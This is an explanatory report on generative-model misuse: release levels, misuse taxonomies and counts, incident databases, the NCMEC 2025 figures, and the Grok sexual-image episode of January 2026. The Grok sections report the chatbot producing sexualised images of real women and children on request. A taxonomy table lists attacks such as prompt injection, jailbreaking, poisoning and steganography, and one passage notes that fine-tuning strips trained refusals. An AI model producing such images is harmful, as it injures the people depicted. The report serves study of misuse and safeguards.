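# Misuse of generative models: documented harms, risk factors and the effect of open release

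## What counts as misuse, and what does it mean to release a model?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request. ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney run on such models. Most people use them for ordinary work or amusement, but some use them to forge evidence, imitate the voice of a victim's relative on the phone, make sexual pictures of a classmate or spread large amounts of propaganda online. How far a developer can prevent such misuse depends a good deal on whether it released the model through its own service or gave people their own copies.

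### What a model consists of

Today's generative models are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that expresses the connection's strength. Training software sets the weights by feeding the network an example, measuring the error in its output, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how large language models, which write text, are trained to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Many image generators are instead trained to remove random noise from a picture. In both cases, everything the model has learned is stored in the weights.

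The first and most expensive stage is pre-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process billions or trillions of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad abilities but no specific purpose, so it will continue harmful text, such as a ransom note, as well as harmless text, such as a recipe.

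Developers then fine-tune the base model, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a helpful assistant or a tool for reading X-rays, and it costs far less than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger model. Anyone who has the weights can therefore alter the model for comparatively little money, because the expensive pre-training is already done.

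Altering a model takes still less computing with an adapter, a small add-on file that gives an existing model a new subject, style or face. It is usually called a LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation". Suppose one layer of a model contains a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter leaves W unchanged and supplies two thin grids, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so that the layer calculates with W + BA. Training has to find only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, about 0.4 per cent as many as in W. People can share the small file and use it with any copy of the same model.

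A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that check requests and outputs, staff who monitor use, and account bans. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which the developer combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software. The outer safeguards stay with the service, so a person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which further fine-tuning can remove.

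### Misuse, malfunction and carelessness

Misuse is the deliberate use of a generative model to harm or deceive. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, similarly define it as an individual or organisation deliberately using the tool for actions that may cause harm. They also count attacks on the models themselves, such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get round the safeguards. Counting these attacks as misuse needs some care, because people jailbreak models for research as well as for crime, and most of the attacks on models in the press reports they collected were demonstrations by researchers.

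Suppose a chatbot produces a court ruling that never existed. If it does so in reply to an honest question, it has malfunctioned. A lawyer is careless if they paste the ruling into a filing without checking it. A litigant who asks for a convincing fake to fool the other side has misused the model. The text could be the same in all three cases, which is one reason software that looks only at outputs cannot reliably detect misuse.

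*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the phrase "unintended misuse" for cases where developers fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose and weaken its safeguards without noticing. Under the definition above, this is carelessness rather than misuse, because the developer meant no harm. It still matters for misuse, because someone else may deliberately use the weakened model to cause harm.

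Intent is also hard for outsiders to establish. Marchal and colleagues inferred it from the context journalists supplied, and they call the result an educated guess. A few kinds of use would be hard to classify even if everyone's motives were known.

A parody clearly labelled as a joke deceives nobody, and it would be odd to call it misuse just because the imitation is good. But a clip can lose its label as soon as someone reposts it. Marchal and colleagues recorded parody as the goal of four impersonations in their collection of 191 reported cases, so counting every case as malicious would slightly overstate the total.

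Undisclosed political advertising is harder to classify. In one case from Marchal and colleagues, consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff used a model to fabricate favourable news stories for the sheriff's campaign website. In another, an Argentine presidential candidate's staff made images of the candidate as a soldier in battle. Marchal and colleagues observe that uses like these often don't break the tool providers' rules. The fabricated stories still fit the definition of misuse, because they only work on voters who believe they are real reporting. The soldier images are closer to ordinary campaign posters, and whether they deceive people depends on how literally people take them.

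Whether pornography counts as misuse depends mostly on consent. Adults may lawfully make and watch sexual material in many countries, and a synthetic picture of a nonexistent adult need not harm or deceive anyone. A sexual deepfake of a real, identifiable person who did not agree to it is misuse even when every viewer knows it is fake. Sexual images of children are also misuse, whether or not anyone mistakes them for photographs. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) points out that filters may fail to distinguish sexual content from other nudity, or consensual content from non-consensual, and that what counts as acceptable varies with culture and local law. Blocking all sexual output therefore blocks some legitimate use, but a developer that allows it needs another way to check consent.

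### From closed to open

Releasing a model can mean anything from putting a chat window on a website to publishing every file used to make it. Solaiman described six levels of access. One of these, staged release, is a schedule in which the developer widens access step by step and watches for trouble between steps. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly finer scale that leaves out the schedule.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
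|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted, through an app or website | Send requests and receive outputs | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted, through a programming interface | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's computers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
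| Weights, data and code, with conditions on use | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

For misuse, the largest step on this scale is from a hosted model to downloadable weights. The developer of a hosted model can restrict or cut off a user who abuses it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress that publishing weights is irreversible. The developer can stop offering the file, but it cannot revoke the copies that people already have, and by default it does not see what they do with them. Licences offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. However, not everyone who can download the largest models can run them,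 because they need more computing power than a home computer has.

Developers can also take a middle position by giving the weights only to approved people. Solaiman judges this approach unreliable, though not worthless. It adds an obstacle, but the developer cannot monitor what each approved person does with the weights.

Most downloadable models are not "open source", although journalists and companies often describe them all that way. Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build a program, and open-source software lets anyone read, change and rebuild it. A model's weights are not source in that sense. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares open weights to a finished artifact that arrives without the blueprint. Nobody can reconstruct from the weights alone which data the developer chose, what it filtered out, or how it ran the training.

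The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish all the data (*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). Many well-known models do not meet the definition. Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, lists Llama and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, as failing the definition.

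"Open-weight" is the more accurate term. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies it to any release whose trained parameters people can download or run locally, whatever the developer does with the data, the code or the licence. In practice, running a model takes more than the weights, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds a description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. Some papers still use older terms. Seger and colleagues, for instance, write "open-sourcing" where they mostly mean publishing the architecture and weights. The distinction matters more to an auditor, who needs the data to check whether a developer trained an image model on pictures of abuse, than to a misuser, who needs only the weights to make such pictures.

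Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos with celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. By mid-January 2018, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*, other users had built a simple application that let anyone do the same. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months so that it could study the risks between releases. In 2022 Stability AI also planned a staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version first and the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers and similar applicants, but in March 2023 a member of the forum 4chan posted a file that let anyone download it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta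 requested takedowns and that forum users said they were already running the model on their own machines. Since then developers have published weights on purpose, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and, in August 2025, OpenAI. By 2026 the best open-weight language models were only months behind the best hosted ones.

### Capability, documented use and harm

Arguments about misuse often fail to distinguish between what a model can do, what people have done with it, and how much damage followed. Voice cloning is an example. In a controlled experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time, which is evidence of capability. Evidence of use comes from documented cases in which criminals used cloned voices or fake video to pose as executives or family members and persuaded victims to send money. To assess the harm, we would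 also need to know how much money people lose to cloned voices in a year and how many of the victims would have fallen for an ordinary caller with a good story, and there is little data on either.

What a model can do is a poor guide to how it will be misused, because criminals need a reason to switch from older methods, which are often cheaper. Most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues found in press reports from January 2023 to March 2024 required very little technical skill. Researchers repeatedly showed that the models themselves could be attacked, but the team found only two such attacks outside research settings. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

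A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is not happening. Covert operators try not to appear in the press, and companies and individuals who have lost money to a fake are often too embarrassed to report it.

The number of cases does not measure the harm. A content farm can publish thousands of machine-written articles that hardly anyone reads, while one fake nude shared around a school can do lasting damage to the girl it depicts. Most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases, which largely collect what somebody noticed and reported. A rising count may therefore reflect more abuse, more reporting, or both.

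## How is misuse classified and counted?

To count misuse, researchers have to decide what makes a single case and how to label it. They have decided differently, so two studies of the same news can give quite different shares for fraud, propaganda and sexual abuse. Most researchers also rely on records that other people keep for other purposes.

### A classification built from cases

Earlier research on malicious uses of AI relied mostly on forecasts and hypothetical scenarios. Marchal and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, published the first large classification built from reported cases. They drafted categories from existing research and revised them against media reports. They found the reports using a proprietary tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, along with keyword searches of news sites and blogs. After removing duplicates and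 irrelevant items, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Two of the researchers read each report separately and discussed their disagreements.

The classification separates people who exploit what a model does well, such as imitating a voice, from people who attack the model itself. The table lists every tactic and how often the team recorded it. One case can involve several tactics.

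| Type | Tactic | What the person does | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Impersonation | Poses as a real person and acts in their name | 55 |
| Exploit | Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies content | 34 |
| Exploit | Sockpuppeting | Invents people or accounts | 31 |
| Exploit | Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or pictures of events | 29 |
| Exploit | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual images of a real adult | 22 |
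| Exploit | Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's features | 20 |
| Exploit | Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission | 11 |
| Exploit | Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual images of children | 9 |
| Exploit | Targeting and personalisation | Tailors an attack to its target | 5 |
| Exploit | Counterfeit | Passes off an imitation as the real work or brand | 3 |
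| Attack | Prompt injection | Slips in instructions that make the model misbehave | 11 |
| Attack | Jailbreaking | Gets round the model's safeguards | 4 |
| Attack | Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 4 |
| Attack | Data exfiltration | Extracts the training data | 3 |
| Attack | Adversarial input | Makes tiny changes to an input to cause errors | 2 |
| Attack | Privacy compromise | Exposes private details from the training data | 2 |
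| Attack | Model diversion | Repurposes a model against its developer's intentions | 2 |
| Attack | Steganography | Hides a message in the output | 1 |
| Attack | Model extraction | Obtains a private model's design or weights | 1 |

Exploitation accounts for 219 of the 249 entries, or 88 per cent. The team sorted the tactics that depict people by whether the person is real, whether the depiction acts in real time, and how someone uses it. Robocalls in President Biden's voice, apparently meant to keep New Hampshire voters at home, count as impersonation. A photograph of detained Indian wrestlers, altered to show them smiling, counts as appropriated likeness. Sexual images have their own categories, partly because platforms generally ban them however people use them.

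The team also gave each case one main goal. Manipulating opinion was the most common, at 26.5 per cent of cases, followed by making money from content or services (20.5), scams and fraud (18.1), research (14.9), harassment (6.4) and reaching a larger audience (3.6). The remaining cases had unclear goals (2.4) or involved parody and terrorism (1.6 each), child abuse and cyberattacks (1.2 each), hate and subversion (0.8 each) and civil unrest (0.4). Market manipulation and surveillance are also listed as goals but do not appear in the count.

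Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of cases, but their table counts tactics, so a scammer who invents a persona and also sends mass messages is counted twice under fraud. The total also includes 37 entries for the researchers' demonstrations. Without them, opinion manipulation rises to 31 per cent, making money to 24 and fraud to 21.

Classifying misuse by goal also hides much of the sexual abuse. Half of the 22 entries for sexual images of adults come under making money, because people sold celebrity deepfakes or charged customers to "undress" someone in a photograph. Only three of the nine entries for sexual images of children come under child abuse, and most of the others come under harassment. The tactics are therefore a better guide to how common a kind of abuse is, while the goals help explain why people do it.

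Most of these cases took little skill because they involved features that anyone can use by typing a request. The two attacks on models that happened outside research were a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures for use as training data and an uncensored chatbot. But the collection can't show how common skilled misuse is, because press reports are likely to miss work such as using a model to disguise malicious code.

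### Other ways to sort the same cases

Later researchers put more weight on who is harmed. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by type of output, people harmed, harm suffered and cause, using 41 categories of harm and 14 of cause. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, or 40 per cent. The 499 incidents also include problems such as made-up court citations and disputes over training data, whereas Marchal and colleagues collected only misuse.

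Unlike a list of tactics, this approach showed that most of the victims had never used the tool that harmed them. An earlier study of 639 incidents with AI of all kinds, which Li and colleagues cite, found the reverse. The difference makes sense, since a person can appear in a fake nude without ever using the tool that made it, while a passenger harmed by a self-driving car was using the car.

Where a report did not establish whether anyone came to harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, one user had a dog put down after consulting a chatbot, and they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. They also have a separate category for "undisclosed or unwelcome use", such as passing off generated work as human, which contains 80 incidents. Some of the content farms that Marchal and colleagues count as misuse would probably go in this category and not be counted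 as malicious.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) presents a scheme for companies that need to estimate financial losses. It classifies 81 of 133 incidents from May to November 2025, or 61 per cent, as misuse. Huwyler's category includes jailbreaking and employees using AI tools that their employer has not approved, so comparing this figure with the 40 per cent above does not show that misuse is growing. The paper is also inconsistent, since its methods section describes unreliable outputs and biases as the most prevalent failures.

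*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms by stage, from collecting training data to using the finished product, with misuse as one of five groups. The scheme is based on 200 publications about text models, so it reflects what researchers write about and does not cover voice cloning.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from many earlier lists, includes a causal scheme that classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether they meant to, and whether it arose before or after deployment. This separates misuse from malfunction quite cleanly, but nearly all misuse is classified the same way on all three criteria. Li and colleagues also point out that the scheme doesn't record who is harmed.

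Companies that host models or content count breaches of their own rules. One ten-category scheme comes from the rules of model hubs, the websites where people share model files. Rule-based counts suit the staff who decide what to remove, but they leave out deceptive uses that no rule forbids. They can also jump when a company rewrites its rules, even if its users' behavior hasn't changed.

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of a company's finance director, phones a clerk to demand an urgent payment of €200,000, and emails an AI-generated invoice to match. The clerk pays. Three of the schemes would treat this fraud as follows.

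| Scheme | Labels | Effect on the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues (tactic and goal) | Impersonation and falsification, for fraud | Two entries under fraud |
| Li and colleagues (harm and victim) | Malicious use; stolen identity for the director, financial loss for the company | One malicious use, two harms |
| MIT causal scheme (actor and intent) | Human, intentional, after deployment | One entry, identical to that for a fake nude |

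A company that counts the accounts it bans for breaking its rules might record one case for a fraudster who used its voice model to phone fifty firms. If the fraudster ran the model on a home computer instead, the company would have no account to ban and would record nothing.

### Who keeps the records

Few governments require anyone to report AI incidents. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the European Union and California had narrow reporting duties in force by May 2026, with New York to follow in 2027, and none of these laws requires the reports to be public. Researchers therefore depend heavily on three databases that collect incidents mostly from the press: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor.

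By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Both sources cover all kinds of AI and include events such as self-driving car crashes, so neither total is a count of misuse.

The OECD total is six times that of the AI Incident Database, mainly because the two collect entries differently. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD uses software to group news articles and a language model to sort them. The software processes four days of news at a time, so an article that appears a week later can create a second entry for the same event. Some OECD entries cover general trends instead of single events.

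Counts also depend on how each database defines an incident. If the clerk in the hypothetical fraud had hung up, the AI Incident Database could still have counted an incident, because its definition includes "near harm". The OECD would more likely have recorded it as a hazard.

Someone also has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell a reporter, and then the story has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters whose effects multiply. If each of the six filters let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2 per cent would enter the database.

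Incident databases cover some victims better than others. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that people submit only a very small fraction of reported incidents to the AI Incident Database, almost always from English-language media. The database also relies heavily on a few enthusiasts. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. In the AIAAIC data that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined, 47 per cent of incidents came from the United States and 6 per cent from China. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that databases record sudden and alarming events but seldom record slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

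Even a database with stable habits can mislead about trends. Its count is roughly the product of three things:

reported cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that in one year use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of cases that reporters cover rises by a third. The count of reported cases doubles (3 × 0.5 × 1.33 = 2), even though harm per use has fallen. To separate these effects, an analyst needs separate figures for use, which companies rarely publish. Mengesha and colleagues suggest building estimates from several sources, such as a census and surveys of how many people encounter scams, and giving no estimate when the evidence is too weak.

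Developers have better information than journalists about their own customers, because they can read the requests and know exactly which model answered them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports describing people they have caught abusing their models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares several of these reports and finds that attackers mainly used language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages. Groups apparently linked to governments also used them for influence operations. The reports include only cases that developers detected and chose to publish. A rise in the number of banned accounts may also reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

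Child-protection hotlines take reports from companies and the public, and some also search for material themselves. They work with the images directly, so their counts depend much less on what journalists find interesting. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts depend on how hard the analysts looked and where, and on whether they could still tell generated images from photographs.

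Police complaint data, such as the FBI's yearly figures on internet crime, include the monetary value of losses that newspapers don't cover. But the data depend on victims coming forward and on what they believe happened. A victim may report a fraudulent phone call without suspecting that the voice was cloned.

Surveys can count harms that victims never reported, but they can greatly overstate rare ones. If 1 per cent of people had lost money to a cloned voice, and 2 per cent of everyone else wrongly thought they had, a survey would show about 3 per cent, three times the true rate, even though nearly everyone answered correctly.

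### The 1.5 million reports of 2025

The number of AI-related reports received by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse online, is a misleading measure of abuse involving AI. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Reports therefore rose more than twentyfold between 2024 and 2025.

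The misunderstanding began with the figures for the first half of 2025, when NCMEC received 485,000 such reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* reported the figures under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. A day later, it added that the number also included attempts to create material. Techdirt points out that this correction still did not address the main problem.

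Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) reported that Amazon had scanned the data it was gathering to train its models, removed files that seemed to show child abuse, and reported them to NCMEC. The scanning software compared a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known abuse images. Amazon said none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

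The confusion came from the reporting form. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the form had one "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons. A company might have found a generated image, a user asking for one, or an old photograph in its training data. Companies could explain the reason in a text field, but Amazon's reports contained almost no detail, not even the file or its fingerprint. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed system, but that no form could make companies supply information they chose to withhold.

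Most of Amazon's reports did not concern abuse material of any kind. Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches to miss as little as possible. When staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from training data, they confirmed 4,376, about one in 250, and the company retracted the rest. Amazon says it had scanned billions of items, so even a tiny error rate could produce this many false reports. With two billion files, for example, one false match in every 1,800 would produce over a million.

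NCMEC now breaks the 2025 total down as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Using AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but its role unclear | over 133,000 |
| Uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | over 30,000 |
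| Abuse material that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. That is about 12 per cent of the headline figure, and under 1 per cent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received that year. It is still a large number, and it doesn't support Pfefferkorn's earlier optimism. When the Amazon story broke, an NCMEC official described the other companies' AI-related reports as arriving in "really, really small volumes", which Pfefferkorn took as good news.

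The same breakdown seems inconsistent with another early statement. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes NCMEC as saying that other large companies had together made only "a handful of reports" about training data, but the table lists more than 12,000. The smaller categories add up to only about 330,000, while EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a total of over 400,000, a figure cited by Childlight, a child-safety institute. Rounding may explain part of this gap.

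NCMEC first gave companies a way to flag individual files as AI-generated in October 2023, so some of the rise in reports since then probably reflects the new option. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If it used that option in them, they made up nearly half of the 67,000 reports flagged that year.

The 1.5 million is therefore a count of reports that companies linked to generative AI, most of which came from a safety check that was nearly always wrong. It does not measure how many images people generated, how many people generated them, or how many children they harmed. NCMEC's own staff produced a better figure for images, labelling more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the reporting companies had flagged just over 11,000.

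### The missing model name

Almost none of these records reliably identify the model behind a case. Victims and schools have only the output, such as a phone call in a cloned voice or a fake nude image. Even the offender may not know which model was used, because many apps rebrand somebody else's model. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that "unknown" was among the most common entries in the AI Incident Database for the organisation that deployed the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the public databases also lack the activity logs and system details needed to trace the model.

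Researchers often don't record the model either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, links each one to the companies that provided and deployed the AI system, but not to the maker of a general-purpose model inside it. That was reasonable for a study of what companies disclose to investors, and adding the model makers did not change its results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* does not record the provider. Marchal and colleagues noted the tool where a report named it, but their search terms included brand names such as GPT, Claude, Llama and Stable Diffusion, which made cases involving famous models easier to find.

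These gaps matter most for the argument over open-weight models. Suppose a database has 100 cases of sexual deepfakes and names the model in only ten, eight of which involve open-weight models. The open-weight share of all 100 cases could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent, because the other 90 could involve any model. The 80 per cent share among the ten known cases would support a narrower estimate only if those cases resembled the rest, and they probably don't, because journalists can trace some tools much more easily than others.

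The available records are also biased in different directions. Developers' threat reports cover abuse of their own hosted services, so they make hosted models look more prominent. Misuse of an open-weight model on someone's own computer goes unrecorded unless its results are discovered. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that in every "nudify" case where reports identified the tool, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that open image models supply the nudify trade, but it doesn't show how large their share is. The finding also doesn't extend to fraud or propaganda, where a hosted chatbot or voice service may work just as well.

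## What harm has sexual deepfake imagery done?

Victims of sexual deepfakes have to live with knowing that other people have seen sexual images of them made without their consent, and they may not be able to get the images taken down. Children also face blackmail and bullying, and survivors of past abuse may find that strangers are making new images of them. Most available figures are counts of images or reports, and researchers know much less about how victims fare afterwards.

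### Adults

The best recent evidence on who is targeted comes from a study of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image. They confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for a sexual image of what looked like a real person and Grok complied. About 81 per cent of the people shown looked feminine and the rest masculine. In 86 per cent of these conversations, the user targeted one person.

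Many of the targets were famous, but not all. The team's software classed 25 per cent of them as content creators, 24 per cent as celebrities, 23 per cent as private individuals, 6 per cent as makers of adult content and 5 per cent as politicians. These percentages are rough, because the software agreed with human judges only 52 per cent of the time. It often confused private individuals with minor online personalities, and Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher.

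In one earlier study, cited in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), men were more likely than women to report that someone had made digitally altered intimate images of them without consent. Younger people, people with disabilities and sexual minorities were also more likely to report this. The gender result differs from that of Fontana and colleagues, but both may be right. Fontana and colleagues counted images on one public platform, where women are the usual targets. A survey can count only people who know about the images and are willing to report them, so it may miss women whose pictures circulate in private forums without their knowledge.

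To make and spread a sexual deepfake, a person used to have to find a suitable tool, get a photograph of the victim, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. "Nudify" websites and apps, which alter a photograph so that the person appears naked, made finding a tool easy, and many of these sites target women specifically. Grok removed most of the remaining effort by letting users request a fake in a public reply to somebody's photograph. The result appeared in the same thread, where the victim and their friends might see it.

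The interview evidence on victims mostly concerns older forms of abuse, such as a former partner posting private photographs. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people about sexual abuse involving images. Beyond the initial shock, the interviewees described broken relationships, isolation and a feeling that their whole existence was under threat. Nobody has shown that deepfakes affect victims in exactly the same way, but some of this harm probably comes from not knowing who has seen a picture or when it will turn up again, and victims have that worry whether the picture is real or fake.

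Platforms can worsen the harm by responding slowly. Fontana and colleagues also describe a 2024 audit of X in which researchers reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright but left the others up for all three weeks of the test.

### Grok in January 2026

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs to undress the people in them or put them in sexual poses, according to Newswav. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users flooded Grok with requests to alter pictures of women and children. One victim was a girl who had posted a selfie before school.

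The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok has made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The centre also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children.

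Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, because in a sample of 20,000 images chance would normally shift a 65 per cent share by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Even if the centre sorted every picture correctly, the true number could easily be anywhere between about 18,500 and 27,500.

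A bigger problem is that the 3 million counts "sexualised" images, a broader category than "sexual deepfakes" that could include images of an invented adult or pictures that people made of themselves. The number of victims is also unknown, because users could make many images of the same person. Still, the *New York Times* separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, while the centre's sample implied almost 2 million in eleven. The two estimates are close enough to leave little doubt about the scale.

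X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could at first still use it to undress people. On 14 January X added technical measures to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress them even then, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X.

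Fontana and colleagues studied only conversations that took place after these restrictions. They found sexual images of apparently real people in about 3 per cent of the conversations in which Grok made an image. This isn't comparable with the centre's earlier figure of 65 per cent. The centre counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and a human reviewer had confirmed it. Without earlier data, they say they cannot tell whether this kind of abuse became less common. The gap between the two figures is so wide that some real fall seems likely, but its size is unknown.

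The restrictions did not end the abuse. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks of the study, and on one day they made up more than 6 per cent of the image conversations. The true rate may have been higher, because the team could not examine 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available. X may have removed some of those pictures because they were abusive.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had banned those nine before they started, it could have prevented about 300 of the images, assuming they didn't open new accounts.

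Grok is a hosted model, so the episode shows that mass abuse does not require downloadable weights. Hosting gives a company ways to prevent misuse, but they protect victims only if the company uses them. In this case, hosting also made the abuse spread faster, because X gave a huge number of people access to the tool at once.

### Three kinds of images of children

Someone can use a generative model to alter a picture of a real child, make new images of a child who was abused in the past, or depict a child who does not exist. The law in some countries treats all three alike, but they cause harm in different ways.

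An altered picture directly harms the child it shows, even if the child has never had any contact with the person who made it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reviews the evidence on these harms. Children have described humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, 84 per cent of teenagers and young adults recognised that fake nudes cause psychological, emotional or reputational harm.

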